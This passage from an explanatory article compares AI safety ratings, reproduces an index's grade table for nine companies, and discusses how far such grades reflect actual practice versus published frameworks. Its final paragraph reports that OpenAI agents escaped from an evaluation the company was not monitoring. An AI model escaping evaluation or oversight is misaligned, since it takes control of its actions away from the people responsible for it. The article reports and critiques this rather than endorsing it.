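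- **Safety Frameworks** covers how a company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk.
- **Governance and Accountability** covers a company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.

| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Governance and Accountability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
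| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The index does not rate Microsoft or Amazon. It also isn't fully independent of SaferAI's work, because the institute took its Safety Frameworks indicators from SaferAI and used some of the same evidence, though its own experts did the grading. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk.

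SaferAI's rating mostly measures documents. A company can raise its score by writing a better framework, but careful work by its staff doesn't count if the framework doesn't mention it. The Future of Life Institute tries to go further in Risk Assessment, where it looks for "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", but most of its evidence still comes from what companies publish. It acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and that it can't easily tell poor practice from poor transparency.

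The grades give some reason for doubt. For all nine companies, the Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks grades differ by at most one step. Companies that write good frameworks may also test well, but the same pattern would appear if experts were mainly rewarding openness in both areas.

The institute's survey came closer to showing what companies actually did. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had not mentioned them in the model card's summary. Readers could not have learned this from the framework. The company also said it had fully implemented everything that version 3.1 of the framework required for the risks it had detected, but the institute could not check that claim. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey.

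OpenAI's grades in the index show how much a single grade can leave out. The institute ranked the company first for Risk Assessment, citing its broad set of tests and use of outside testers. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation that the company wasn't monitoring. Even a later deadline might not have changed that grade, because none of the six Risk Assessment indicators covers monitoring. The index covers monitoring under Existential Safety, where OpenAI got a D+.
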